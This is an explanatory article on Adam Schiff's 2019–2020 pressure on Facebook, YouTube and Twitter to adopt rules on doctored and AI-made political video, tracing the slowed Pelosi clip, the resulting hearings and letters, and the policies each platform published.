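# Adam Schiff's pressure on social media platforms over manipulated political video, 2019–2020

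## The altered Pelosi video of May 2019 and what each platform did with it

In 2019 and 2020 Adam Schiff, a California Democrat who then chaired the US House Intelligence Committee, pressed Facebook, Google and Twitter to adopt rules on doctored and AI-made video before the November 2020 presidential election. He had no law to enforce, so he used a hearing, letters and public statements. By early February 2020 all three companies had published some form of rules, with Google's covering YouTube. Critics objected that such rules could restrict satire and ordinary political editing, and that a powerful official should not pressure private companies over what their users may post. The dispute grew out of an altered video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, which each company handled differently.

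### The clip and its spread

On 22 May 2019 Pelosi gave an on-stage interview at a conference of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington. President Trump had just walked out of a meeting on infrastructure with her and Senator Chuck Schumer. Pelosi told the audience that the meeting had been "very, very, very strange" and that Trump's refusal to cooperate with congressional investigations amounted to a cover-up.

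At 1:29 that afternoon a Facebook page named Politics WatchDog posted a clip of the interview in which Pelosi seemed to slur her words. Someone had slowed the recording to about 75 per cent speed. Slowing a recording also deepens the voice, and Harwell (2019), in *‘Sexist’ videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral*, reported for the Washington Post that the editor appeared to have adjusted the pitch so that she still sounded like herself. The fact-checking group FactCheck.org, in *Manipulated Video Targeting Pelosi Goes Viral*, timed the clip at 3 minutes 7 seconds, more than 40 seconds longer than the same passage on the public-affairs channel C-SPAN. That is consistent with the estimated slowdown, since about 140 seconds of speech lasts 187 seconds at three-quarter speed.

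Valverde (2019), in *Viral video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down her speech*, collected the forensic evidence for PolitiFact, another fact-checking organisation. One expert found signs of stretching in the audio, and another found duplicate frames in a pattern unlikely to occur in an original recording. The experts were more cautious about whether the distortion was deliberate, since poor streaming or a faulty capture can also distort speech. Such a fault would hardly explain a steady, pitch-corrected slowdown, however. Nobody has established who made the edit. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the man the Daily Beast identified as the original uploader said he had posted the clip but not created it.

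By the morning of Friday 24 May, the Politics WatchDog post had more than 2.3 million views and 46,000 shares, and commenters were calling Pelosi "drunk" and "a babbling mess". Rudy Giuliani, Trump's personal lawyer, tweeted a link to it and asked what was wrong with her, then deleted the tweet. Other Facebook pages posted copies. Popular Information's *10 million fake views* counted 3.56 million Facebook views by 27 May across the slowed clip and other deceptively edited Pelosi videos. More than half a million of those came from an unofficial Ivanka Trump page whose administrators were in Pakistan and Portugal.

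The 2019 Pelosi video was a cheapfake, a misleading video made by ordinary editing, such as slowing, cutting or reordering, without AI. Paris and Donovan coined the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* for deception that needs only cheap, accessible software or none at all, and they list slowing among its methods. Many people called the clip a deepfake, but a deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with machine learning so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The distinction mattered because a rule limited to AI-made video would not have covered the clip that started the argument. Hany Farid, a digital-forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Harwell that deepfakes posed a real threat but that this "low-tech fake" pointed to a larger one, people's readiness to believe the worst of their opponents.

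A different Pelosi video circulated the same week, and press coverage sometimes confused the two. On the evening of 23 May Trump tweeted a montage from Fox Business with the caption "PELOSI STAMMERS THROUGH NEWS CONFERENCE", which drew over 6 million views on Twitter within days. It combined about 30 seconds of pauses and stumbles from a briefing of about 20 minutes. Pelosi's deputy chief of staff called it "doctored", but Valverde compared it with other footage of the briefing and found no change to her voice. Farid told Nichols (2019), in *After doctored Pelosi video, expert warns of unchecked ‘misinformation campaigns’*, that the montage was unfair but openly a string of clips, and that the same treatment would make anyone who speaks as much as Pelosi look bad. Selective cutting can produce a cheapfake, so the montage is a borderline case, but viewers could see its cuts and had no such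 sign that the other clip had been slowed.

### Three companies, three rulebooks

YouTube removed the slowed clip on the afternoon of Thursday 23 May. In its public statement, it cited only "clear policies"; Kern, in *Facebook, Google, Twitter Detail How to Address Deepfake Videos*, later identified the rule as YouTube's policy on deceptive practices. The clip remained on the site because users kept uploading new copies.

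Twitter left the clip up and declined to comment. According to a Washington Post report reprinted by IOL, Twitter permitted "inaccurate statements about an elected official" so long as they did not involve election manipulation or voter suppression. Its media policy banned gore and adult content but did not mention deceptively altered video (Ferran, Gallagher and Parkinson, 2019, *Manipulated Nancy Pelosi video may be a sign of things to come*).

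Facebook, where much of the clip's audience had seen it, also kept it up, but labeled it and reduced its distribution. The company told the Post that it had no policy requiring users' posts to be true. Google and Facebook both accepted that the clip was altered, but they had different rules for what to do about it.

### How labelling and demotion worked on Facebook

Facebook used both labelling, which means leaving a post up with a notice that it is false or altered, and demotion, which means showing a post to fewer people without removing it. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (Rosen and Lyons, 2019) set out the strategy behind them six weeks before the Pelosi clip appeared. Facebook removed posts that broke its Community Standards. It allowed misinformation that did not otherwise break them, but tried to limit its spread and give readers more context.

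Facebook relied on outside fact-checkers to decide what counted as misinformation. They were accredited by the International Fact-Checking Network, part of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school. *Hard Questions* (Lyons, 2018) described the procedure. Software picked out posts that might be false, using signals such as user reports and comments expressing disbelief, and fact-checkers could also choose posts themselves. A fact-checker then rated the post and wrote an article explaining the rating. If the rating was "false", Facebook ranked the post lower in News Feed, the main stream of posts each user sees, placed the article beneath it, warned people who tried to share it and notified those who already had. Facebook also reduced the reach of all posts from Pages that repeatedly shared false material, and barred those Pages from advertising or earning money.

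By Facebook's own figures, a "false" rating cut a post's future views by more than 80 per cent on average, so the total effect depended heavily on how quickly the post was rated. CNN (2019) established that Facebook began to suppress the Pelosi post only after 9 p.m. on 23 May, some 32 hours after it went up, when Lead Stories published *Video Does NOT Show House Speaker Pelosi Drunk As A Skunk* (2019). PolitiFact published its own check the next morning. By then the post had about four-fifths of the 2.8 million views that Nichols reported for the following Monday. The slower growth afterwards does not prove that demotion worked, since most viral posts fade within days.

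Demotion also did not stop people who already had the clip from sharing it. A week later, Poynter (2019) found that the Politics WatchDog post of the altered video had more than 88,000 reactions, shares and comments, while all the fact-checks together had about 19,000.

Facebook's label told users that there was "additional reporting" on the video and linked to the fact-checks. Poynter's *The Pelosi fake* (2019) found this vague for such a blatant fake and cited plainer wording from the technology journalist Casey Newton, "This video has been distorted to change its meaning." Facebook explained its caution by citing research in which marking a post as false could increase its spread, according to Axios' *Doctored Pelosi video shows Facebook's challenge ahead of 2020*. The notice was also easy to miss. The Day's *Facebook defends decision to leave up fake Pelosi video* reported that an expanded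 view of the video carried no warning, and quoted a user who asked, a day and a half after the label was added, why Pelosi had not been arrested for being drunk at work.

### Facebook's defence and Pelosi's reply

Monika Bickert, Facebook's vice president for product policy and counterterrorism, defended the decision on CNN on 24 May. She told the host, Anderson Cooper, that users should "make their own informed choice about what to believe". She said Facebook's job was to get accurate information to them, and that independent fact-checkers should decide what was accurate. Facebook would remove content, she said, when violence or public safety was at issue. When Cooper asked why Facebook deleted billions of fake accounts but not an obviously fake video, she answered that fake accounts broke the Community Standards, but she did not justify the rule. Cooper also argued that a company making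 money from news had a duty to get it right, and Bickert replied that Facebook was in the social media business, not the news business.

Her argument depended on users knowing that the video was false. She told Cooper that anybody who saw it in News Feed, shared it or had shared it was "being alerted that this video is false". That description was generous, since the notice was about additional reporting. A company statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Pelosi slams Facebook as ‘enablers of false information’ over doctored video* made the case better by separating the right to post from the right to an audience. Facebook would let people post such a video as a form of expression but would not show it at the top of News Feed.

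Democrats in Congress were not persuaded. Representative David Cicilline told Facebook to "fix this now!", and Senator Brian Schatz complained that its staff, so responsive on legislation, "suddenly get marbles in their mouths" over a fake video. On 29 May, in an interview with the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, published as *Nancy Pelosi*, Pelosi accused Facebook of "lying to the public" by keeping up something it knew to be false. She said she had thought Facebook an unwitting victim when Russian operatives used the platform to interfere in the 2016 presidential election, but the decision to keep the video up led her to call the company "willing enablers". The inference is weak, because leaving up a labelled video in 2019 is poor evidence of what Facebook knew about covert Russian accounts three years earlier. At a public event the same day, she said that women who saw such treatment might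 decide not to run for office.

### The Zuckerberg deepfake

Two British artists, Bill Posters and Daniel Howe, soon tested whether Facebook would hold to its position when the target was its own chief executive. On 7 June Posters uploaded a video to Instagram, which Facebook owns, showing Mark Zuckerberg at a desk and boasting of "total control of billions of peoples stolen data". This one was a deepfake, as PolitiFact explained. The artists had worked with Canny AI, an Israeli start-up, to alter a real news clip from 2017, and they laid a new voice track over it. The voice sounded only slightly like Zuckerberg's, according to the New York Times article *A Fake Zuckerberg Video Challenges Facebook’s Rules*.

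Most reports described the video as a test of Facebook's rules, although a founder of Canny said its purpose was to educate the public about AI. A spokeswoman for Instagram, which Facebook owns, promised to treat it the same way as the Pelosi clip, with the outcome again depending on fact-checkers. The video had only about 2,000 views when the press noticed it on 11 June, and later passed 100,000, according to the artist's own site (Bill Posters, 2020). The coverage came just before Schiff's committee held a hearing on deepfakes on 13 June.

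Zuckerberg addressed the Pelosi clip on 26 June at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado. Some outlets reported that he had apologized for leaving it up, but Pressman (2019), in *Why Mark Zuckerberg’s Not Apologizing For That Fake Nancy Pelosi Video*, checked the recording and found that Zuckerberg had only called Facebook's slowness an "execution mistake". Zuckerberg still thought that Facebook should not forbid people to say false things to their friends, and that its duty was to stop falsehoods from spreading fast.

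He blamed the delay on Facebook's software, which had taken more than a day to flag the clip, and told the audience that fact-checkers rated it within an hour of seeing it. CNN had reported instead that fact-checkers needed time to find forensic experts. Both explanations may be right. Lead Stories credited the Washington Post with "the heavy lifting" and could move quickly, while PolitiFact consulted its own experts and published later. The Post had also asked Facebook for comment before its first story ran, so the company had been alerted to the clip before any partner rated it, but its procedure had no step for acting on such an alert.

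At Aspen, Zuckerberg also conceded that there was "a good case that deep fakes are different from traditional misinformation" and that Facebook might remove them outright. Pressman quickly saw a problem with removing only deepfakes, because a propagandist's video would stay up if it was made with conventional editing rather than AI.

### Schiff's office and Section 230

Schiff had become chairman of the House Intelligence Committee in January 2019, when Democrats took control of the House. As chairman, he could choose the subjects of hearings, call witnesses and, under House and committee rules, issue subpoenas for testimony and documents. The committee mainly oversees the intelligence agencies. It began examining social media because of the Russian operation of 2016, and it first questioned Google, Facebook and Twitter together in November 2017, as Schiff recalled at a hearing (House Intelligence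 Committee transcript, 2020). Neither he nor the committee could order a company to take down a video or fine it for refusing. Other committees handled most bills to regulate online platforms.

The companies also had legal protection whether they kept the video up or removed it. Section 230, passed in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post by barring courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of material somebody else supplied. Pelosi could have sued whoever altered the clip, but a defamation suit against Facebook for hosting it would almost certainly have failed. Another clause protects platforms that remove, in good faith, material they consider objectionable, so users whose copies YouTube deleted also had little recourse. The law has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual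 property, but none that clearly covered a slowed-down video of a politician. Congress could amend Section 230, and a House chairman could threaten to try, but in 2019 any such bill also had to pass a Republican Senate and go to Trump for signature.

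## Schiff's case for platform rules before the 2020 election

Schiff first raised deepfakes with the intelligence agencies, eight months before the altered Pelosi clip appeared. At that stage he treated deepfakes mainly as a possible weapon for hostile states. On 13 September 2018 Schiff, then the senior Democrat on a Republican-led committee, wrote to Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, with Stephanie Murphy, a Florida Democrat, and Carlos Curbelo, a Florida Republican. They asked the agencies to "report to Congress and the public" on technology for fabricating audio, video and still images, according to Vice's *Lawmakers Demand Intelligence Community Release a Report on Deepfakes*. FedScoop reported that they also asked whether a foreign entity had already used the technology to deceive and what Congress could do. They feared that people would stop trusting recordings as "objective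 depictions of reality", a phrase quoted in The Hill's *House lawmakers urge top intel official to probe national security threat*.

### The hearing of June 2019

Nine months later, Schiff had a domestic example and was addressing the platforms. In his opening statement in the House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), he played a clip of a journalist's cloned voice deceiving the journalist's mother and another that put Senator Elizabeth Warren's face on the body of the comedian Kate McKinnon. He showed four portraits and asked which were real, and none were. He asked members to imagine a deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe, or an audio recording of two world leaders that a hacker claimed to have stolen.

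The 2019 Pelosi video was much cruder than these demonstrations, and Schiff acknowledged that it was a cheapfake. He used it to show how fast a fake could spread, since it had drawn millions of views within 48 hours. His warning combined the realism of the demonstrations with the reach of the Pelosi video, but he had no example of a political deepfake that had both.

Schiff said that "now is the time for social media companies to put in place policies" because by 2021 it would be too late. He did not say what the policies should contain. He asked questions about the two most contentious matters but took no position on either. He asked Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, whether it was time to end the platforms' immunity under Section 230 and hold them to a standard of care. He also asked whether it had been appropriate for one company to leave the Pelosi video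 up with a label. Citron favoured narrowing the immunity and thought the video should have come down. Schiff did not return to either point in his later questions.

### The letters of July 2019

No company had testified in June, so Schiff wrote to the chief executives of Facebook, Google and Twitter on 15 July. VOA's *House Intelligence Chief Presses Social Media Companies on Deepfake Policies* quoted him as writing that he was "gravely concerned the experience of 2016 may have just been the prologue". He asked the companies what formal policies they had on deepfakes, what research they were doing to detect them, and how they had responded to the Pelosi clip. He also asked Google whether deepfakes appeared in YouTube advertising, and Twitter how many views the Pelosi video had received there, according to *Google, Facebook, Twitter put on notice about deepfakes in 2020 election*.

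These were requests for information, and none of the reported questions included a demand that a company adopt a particular rule or remove a particular video. Still, a company has a reason to write a policy if it must tell a committee chairman whether it has one.

In replies dated 31 July, all three companies said they were considering changes. Schiff acknowledged that they had "begun thinking seriously" about deepfakes, but said they were "far from ready" and needed policies and technology to stop malicious actors, "whether foreign or domestic", from exploiting their platforms (The Hill, *Social media companies consider deepfake policy changes after Pelosi video*, 2019).

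### From written policies to fast removal

His requests became more definite in January 2020, when Facebook announced a ban on certain deepfakes. Schiff called it "a sensible and responsible step" and hoped that YouTube and Twitter would follow, according to Biometric Update's *House Intelligence Committee chairman praised Facebook policy on deepfakes*. He said it would be vital to see whether Facebook could detect deepfakes quickly enough to stop them going viral, and he made "speedy takedowns the utmost priority". He also planned to watch how Facebook handled cheapfakes, which the ban did not cover.

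Some fellow Democrats were much harsher than Schiff. Representative Jan Schakowsky, who chaired a House subcommittee on consumer protection, called the policy "wholly inadequate" because it would have done nothing about the Pelosi clip. Schiff had noticed the same gap but treated it as something still to be fixed. He also noted that Congress had set up a prize competition for detection technology in a recent intelligence authorisation act.

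On 18 June 2020 his committee questioned Facebook, Twitter and Google in a remote hearing on foreign influence operations. A Republican had signed his first letter on deepfakes, but the committee's Republicans did not attend the hearing. Rev's *Facebook, Twitter, Google Testimony Transcript on Election Interference, Disinformation* (2020) records Schiff complaining that they had again stayed away from the committee's work. In his opening statement, *Emerging Trends in Online Foreign Influence Operations* (2020), he credited the companies with real progress against covert foreign accounts but was less sure of their new rules on manipulated media, the platforms' umbrella term for altered or fabricated video, audio and images. He said it remained to be seen whether the companies could "detect and remove sinister manipulated media at speed", and that a policy that took effect only after millions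 of people had seen a falsehood was "only a partial response at best".

Eleven days later, at a George Washington University forum, Schiff said he saw signs of change at Twitter but that Facebook would have to be "pulled and dragged" into responsibility. He was most pointed about Google, which he accused of disclosing "as little as possible" so that nobody could criticise it for inaction (Sanz, 2020, *Adam Schiff accuses social media companies of misinformation negligence*). Google referred ABC News to a transparency report showing that YouTube had removed more than 6 million videos in the first quarter of 2020, but the most common reason was spam, so the total did not answer Schiff's complaint. Asked what could be done before the election, he hinted at removing the Section 230 immunity, which went further than his question to Citron a year earlier.

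### Spread and correction

Schiff's demand for speed depended first on the claim that many people who see a fake never see the correction. At the 2019 hearing he asked how many viewers of the Pelosi clip would learn that it was fake. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, replied that "a tiny minority" would, but added that this was "the assumption". He was reasoning from the general tendency of fact-checks to reach fewer people than the stories they correct, and cited no survey of the clip's viewers. The clip may be an exception, since much of the national coverage presented it as fake from the start.

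There is better evidence that false news generally spreads faster than true news. *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, traced about 126,000 cascades of fact-checked stories on Twitter. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. This supports Schiff's concern about speed, although the study did not compare false stories with their own corrections.

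He also told the committee that a person who later accepts that a video is forged may never completely lose the bad impression it left, a point he attributed to psychologists. Experiments largely support this. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), the political scientist Emily Thorson gave people false negative information about a political candidate and immediately corrected it. Participants accepted the correction but still thought less of the candidate than people who had never seen the claim.

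Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested the same idea with deepfakes in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). In three experiments, participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some were warned that the video was fake. Many of those warned still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. This is the most direct support for Schiff's premise, and it counts against relying on labels alone. The experiments do not show how large or lasting the effect would be for a politician like Pelosi, about whom most voters had long since made up their minds.

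If warnings leave some of the damage in place, it matters more to keep people from seeing the fake at all, either by removing it or by demoting it early enough. Schiff's preference for fast takedowns follows from his premise, but he never said how certain a company should be before it acted, or how many mistakes he would accept. At the 2019 hearing David Doermann, who had run the Pentagon's media forensics programme, said that with the right hardware he could check a single video with high confidence in 15 or 20 minutes. Checking everything users uploaded was the unsolved problem. Schiff then asked whether analysts might one day be able to say only that a recording was, for example, 75 per cent likely to be a forgery. Doermann expected that some cases would never be settled. In such cases, a rule that puts speed first will remove some genuine recordings.

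Schiff's June 2020 statement is also hard to reconcile with the premise that false impressions survive correction. He ended it by calling the promotion of credible, verified information "the best and only corrective measure" against misinformation. If the premise is true, better information cannot be enough, and most of his earlier statements assumed that it was not.

### The liar's dividend

Schiff also warned that fakes could do harm even if no one believed them, because once fakes are common, dishonest people can dismiss real recordings as fake. Citron and Robert Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, named this advantage the "liar's dividend". Citron told the committee that liars were already benefiting from it, and cited President Trump's reported denials of the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which he boasts of groping women. Schiff added that the White House had called so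 much accurate reporting "fake" that people no longer knew what the word meant. He asked how schools could teach pupils to question what they saw without teaching them to distrust everything.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can regain support by falsely calling true stories misinformation. In five survey experiments, they presented more than 15,000 American adults with reports of real political scandals, followed by various responses from the politician. The false claim won back more support than an apology or silence. It worked against written reports but largely failed against video, the medium that most worried Adam Schiff. The experiments took place before convincing video generators were widely available, so video evidence may since have become easier to dismiss.

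At least one prominent politician has tried to exploit the liar's dividend by dismissing real evidence as fake. In August 2024, Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at a Detroit airport was AI-made, but footage from many other cameras showed that the crowd was real. A private recording with only one source would be much harder to defend against such a claim.

The liar's dividend is a weaker argument for platform rules than the persistence of false impressions. A rule against manipulated media does not apply to a politician who calls a genuine recording fake, because the politician has not posted any. Removing deepfakes might still help indirectly by making them less common, and so making such denials less plausible.

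### Why the platforms

Schiff turned to the companies partly because he saw little chance of holding the people who made the fakes accountable. He told Citron that the tools were cheap and available to novices, that it was hard to establish who had used them, and that it was not practical to bring people "halfway around the world" to justice. By June 2020 he had two more reasons. Only the companies could see the technical traces linking accounts, and he did not trust the White House to tell Congress about foreign interference that helped Trump.

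That reasoning is strongest for covert foreign operations and fits American politics less well. Clint Watts, a disinformation researcher and another of Schiff's witnesses, suggested as much when he said that the greatest threat might come from home. The Daily Beast traced the 2019 Pelosi video to a man in New York, though he denied having made it, and Trump's lawyer helped spread it. In October 2025, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, openly posted a deepfake of Senator Chuck Schumer speaking words from an interview he had given a reporter. Congress or a state could regulate a national party directly, so platforms are not the only practical point of control when a party is the author.

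The witnesses also doubted that three companies could contain the problem. Watts expected manipulators to move to whichever platform had the weakest rules, so he wanted common standards across the industry. Clark warned that users could quickly set up new platforms to evade existing ones' rules.

### Deepfakes in the 2020 and 2024 elections

Schiff based his deadline on a forecast that viral deepfakes could pollute the 2020 election, which did not happen. On 1 October 2020, the broadcaster NPR ran a story headlined *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* The best-known use of AI fakery that autumn was a profile picture. NBC News reported that a document alleging corrupt dealings by Joe Biden's son Hunter carried the name of a nonexistent investigator, whose portrait was computer-generated, like the four Schiff had shown his committee.

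Cheapfakes, unlike deepfakes, did appear during the campaign. In February 2020 Trump shared the State of the Union clip, which re-edited footage of Pelosi tearing up her copy of his speech. The 2020 Pelosi video, which circulated from 30 July, was altered to make her seem drunk. Schiff's January warning about cheaper methods therefore predicted the campaign better than the scenarios he had described at the hearing. The absence of deepfakes is not good evidence that the new rules deterred them, since people who wanted to mislead voters could do so with ordinary editing software.

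By 2024 the technology was far better and easier to use. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. This was close to what Schiff had feared, but the call bypassed the platforms, and within weeks Steve Kramer, an American political consultant, admitted that he had commissioned it. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

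Broader counts suggest that such cases were a small part of the misinformation that year. Meta, Facebook's parent company, reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections in 2024. That figure excludes misinformation the fact-checkers never saw. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), examined political uses of AI from around the world and found no deceptive intent in half of them. They judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Neither count measures whether a deepfake changed anyone's vote, and a single convincing fake on the eve of an election could matter more than its share of the total suggests.

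### Later letters to the platforms

Schiff kept writing to the companies after 2020, but manipulated video was no longer the main subject. In December 2022 he and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse urged Meta to keep its election misinformation policies in force all year and to uphold Trump's suspension (Office of Senator Whitehouse, 2022). In June 2023 he and other members of Congress wrote to YouTube with questions about changes to its election misinformation policy (Office of Representative Schiff, 2023). The changes concerned false claims about the conduct of elections, which can be made without altered footage.

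In October 2024, weeks before he won a seat in the Senate, Schiff and a handful of Democratic colleagues wrote to the heads of companies including Meta, X, Google, TikTok and Microsoft. National Review reported that they asked how the companies were preparing for misinformation in that year's election. The purpose was similar to that of the 2019 letters, but this letter addressed misinformation in general.

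Schiff returned to the subject of deepfakes on 13 January 2026, when he and seven other Democratic senators sent *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026) to Alphabet, Meta, X, TikTok, Snap and Reddit. The letter was about sexualised AI images made without the subjects' consent (non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII) and did not discuss elections. Users had been asking Grok, the chatbot on X, to put women from uploaded photographs into bikinis, and the senators also cited reports of sexualised AI images of what appeared to be underage girls.

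The senators made nine requests in the letter. Among other things, they asked whether company definitions covered images that were sexual but not nude, how the companies stopped users from profiting from them, and whether they notified victims. They also told the companies to preserve internal messages and policy drafts. In 2019 Schiff had asked the platforms about fakes that users made elsewhere and uploaded. By 2026 some of the same companies were supplying the tools to make them, and the senators asked what safeguards kept their chatbots and image generators from producing such pictures.

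## What the platforms answered and the rules they published

### The replies of July 2019

None of the three companies committed to a new rule on manipulated media in its 31 July 2019 reply to Schiff. Twitter gave the most detail. Carlos Monje, its director of public policy, wrote that the company had identified two edited Pelosi videos on its service. The slowed clip had 797 views, nine retweets and 17 likes, according to The Hill, while the visibly edited montage Trump had tweeted had about 6.37 million views and 31,107 retweets. Twitter may have missed some copies of the slowed clip, and users had had two months to delete others, but the montage had roughly 8,000 times as many recorded views.

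Neither video broke Twitter's rules. According to Kern, Monje promised that Twitter would remove deepfakes that spread misinformation in violation of its election integrity policy. The promise added little, because the policy already prohibited that misinformation. Monje also wrote that any solution would have to protect "parody, satire and political commentary".

Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president for government affairs and public policy, wrote that the company might update its policies if it found gaps in them, and pointed to YouTube's existing policy on deceptive practices. Facebook's Kevin Martin replied that the company had recently consulted more than 50 experts in technology, policy, media and law. Facebook was still deciding whether to treat deepfakes differently from other false content, and how to apply any such rule consistently.

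### Three tests for manipulated media

Facebook published its rule first, on 6 January 2020. The announcement, reproduced in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020), set two conditions, and Facebook would remove a video only if it met both:

- Someone had edited or synthesised the video, beyond adjustments for clarity or quality, in ways that an average person would not notice and that would probably mislead a viewer into thinking a subject "said words that they did not actually say".
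- The video was the product of AI or machine learning that "merges, replaces or superimposes content" so that the result looks authentic.

Facebook's rule exempted parody, satire, and video edited only to omit words or change their order. Videos the rule did not cover were still subject to fact-checking and to Facebook's other standards, such as those on nudity and voter suppression.

YouTube followed on 3 February, the day of the Iowa caucuses, with a post on how it supported elections. It called its rules "established" policies and gave examples of how they applied. It prohibited content that someone had "technically manipulated or doctored" to mislead users, if the content went beyond clips taken out of context and might pose "a serious risk of egregious harm". The rule covered any method of editing, but YouTube did not define egregious harm. Its only example, a video doctored to make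 it appear that a government official was dead, was too extreme to give much guidance on ordinary political smears. YouTube relied on demoting material that came close to breaking its rules. It said that changes to its recommendation system in 2019 had cut the time Americans spent watching such material through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to by an average of 70 per cent.

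Twitter announced its rule a day later and began labelling on 5 March. Roth and Achuthan, who worked on site integrity and product management at the company, wrote that Twitter would consider whether the media had been significantly and deceptively altered or fabricated, whether the user had shared it deceptively, for example by claiming that it showed reality, and whether it was likely to affect public safety or cause serious harm. Deceptive alteration was enough for Twitter to add a label or other context, and it would usually also reduce the post's visibility and warn people before they retweeted it. Twitter would remove a post only if it was likely to cause harm, such as a threat to someone's physical safety, a risk of mass violence, or voter suppression.

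Twitter had asked the public to comment on a draft rule and received more than 6,500 responses. Nearly nine in ten respondents accepted warning labels on significantly altered content, whereas 55 per cent of those in the United States accepted removing all misleading altered media. The respondents chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample, but their preferences match the rule Twitter adopted, under which it would usually label such media and delete it only in exceptional cases.

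### The rules applied to three videos

The table applies the published tests, as written, to the 2019 Pelosi video, the State of the Union clip, and the deepfake Schiff had asked his committee to imagine, in which a candidate takes a bribe. The Facebook column covers only removal, because a video that stayed up could still be labeled and demoted if fact-checkers rated it false.

| Video | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
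|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 Pelosi video (slowed, no AI) | Stays up. Pelosi spoke every word, and the editor used no AI. | Unclear. The editing misleads, but "egregious harm" is doubtful. | Label. The editor changed the timing and hid the change. Removal is unlikely. |
| State of the Union clip (real footage, reordered) | Stays up. The editor used no AI and invented no words. | Probably stays up, as closer to a clip taken out of context. | Probably a label for the altered sequence, though viewers can see the cuts. |
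| Deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe | Removal if the candidate speaks invented words. A silent version stays up. | Removal if YouTube judges the harm egregious. | Label. Removal only if Twitter finds a serious harm of the kind it listed. |

Facebook would have left up a silent deepfake of a candidate pocketing an envelope of cash, a version of the scenario Schiff had used to explain the danger. The video would have met the AI condition, but it would not have made the candidate appear to say anything. Schiff's other example, a supposedly stolen recording of two world leaders, also fell outside the rule if it was audio alone, because the rule covered only video.

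Meta later explained the rule's focus on speech to its Oversight Board, which the company created to review its moderation decisions. Meta said that when it introduced the rule, it considered videos involving speech the most misleading and the easiest to detect reliably (Oversight Board, *Altered Video of President Biden*, 2024). Ease of detection is a reasonable basis for deciding what to enforce first, but it does not justify knowingly leaving up a video of a fabricated bribe once someone has identified it.

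### What happened to the two later Pelosi videos

The State of the Union clip appeared within days of the new rules. On 4 February 2020, Pelosi tore up her copy of Trump's speech after he finished it. Two days later, Trump shared a video that repeated the tearing between passages of the speech, so that she seemed to be ripping up his tributes to guests such as a Second World War airman. Her office asked Facebook and Twitter to take it down, and both refused. Facebook said the clip did not break its policy, and its spokesman Andy Stone publicly asked whether her staff were suggesting that the president had not made the remarks or that she had not torn the speech. Both had happened, but not in the order shown, and Facebook's rule expressly allowed reordered words.

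Twitter's rule was not yet in force when Trump posted the State of the Union clip. Twitter first applied it on 8 March, when it labelled a video that Dan Scavino, the White House social media director, had posted and Trump had retweeted. The video cut a sentence of Joe Biden's short so that he seemed to endorse Trump's re-election. Twitter's decision to label a simple cut suggests that it might also have labelled the State of the Union clip if Trump had posted it a month later.

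The 2020 Pelosi video was much closer to the 2019 clip, since an editor had again slowed her speech. Facebook kept it up with a "partly false" label, and it passed 2 million views there within days. YouTube, Twitter and TikTok removed copies. Facebook did what its rule implied, and its response matched the one it gave in 2019. YouTube and Twitter went further than a strict reading of their rules would suggest, since a video of a politician seeming drunk poses little threat to public safety. Their rules left more room for judgement, which made them more useful against this clip but harder for users to predict.

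### The video that Facebook's ban missed

Schakowsky and Schiff were right that the new ban did not cover the 2019 Pelosi video, and Facebook confirmed to reporters that the clip would stay up. Pelosi's deputy chief of staff, Drew Hammill, replied that the real problem was Facebook's refusal to stop disinformation, whatever technology people used to make it.

Monika Bickert defended the narrow scope before a House consumer protection subcommittee on 8 January. *Testimony of Monika Bickert* (2020) describes the policy as designed to prohibit "the most sophisticated attempts to mislead people". Facebook's fact-checking partners, by then more than 50 worldwide, would still handle spliced video and other cruder edits. If they rated a post false or partly false, Facebook would demote it and add a warning screen. The warning screen improved on the vague notice of May 2019, but it depended on the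 same review queue that had been too slow for the original clip.

In her blog post, she also gave a reason for preferring labels to removal. If Facebook removed every manipulated video that fact-checkers rated false, the videos "would still be available elsewhere on the internet", as quoted in Hyperallergic's *Critics Say Facebook's Measures to Limit Manipulated Videos Are Insufficient*. By leaving them up with a label, Facebook could at least tell people they were false. This argument has some force for a clip already circulating widely, because anyone who sees it on Facebook also sees the correction. But deepfakes would be available elsewhere too, and Facebook had just decided to remove those. The argument justifies treating the two kinds of video differently only if deepfakes are more harmful or labels work less well on them, and she did not show either in the post.

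Bickert also told the subcommittee that Facebook wanted "a consistent approach across platforms". Within a month the three companies had adopted three different tests.

### Did Schiff's letters cause the rules?

Facebook and Twitter had started their work before Schiff sent his letters. VOA noted that Zuckerberg had said in June 2019 that Facebook was considering a policy on deepfakes. On 26 June Nick Pickles, a Twitter policy official, told the House Homeland Security Committee that his company was exploring action "through both policy and product". Facebook's reply to Schiff cited consultations with more than 50 experts, which it could hardly have arranged in the 16 days since his letter. Bickert gave the same figure in January 2020, which suggests that much of the consultation was complete by the time of the reply.

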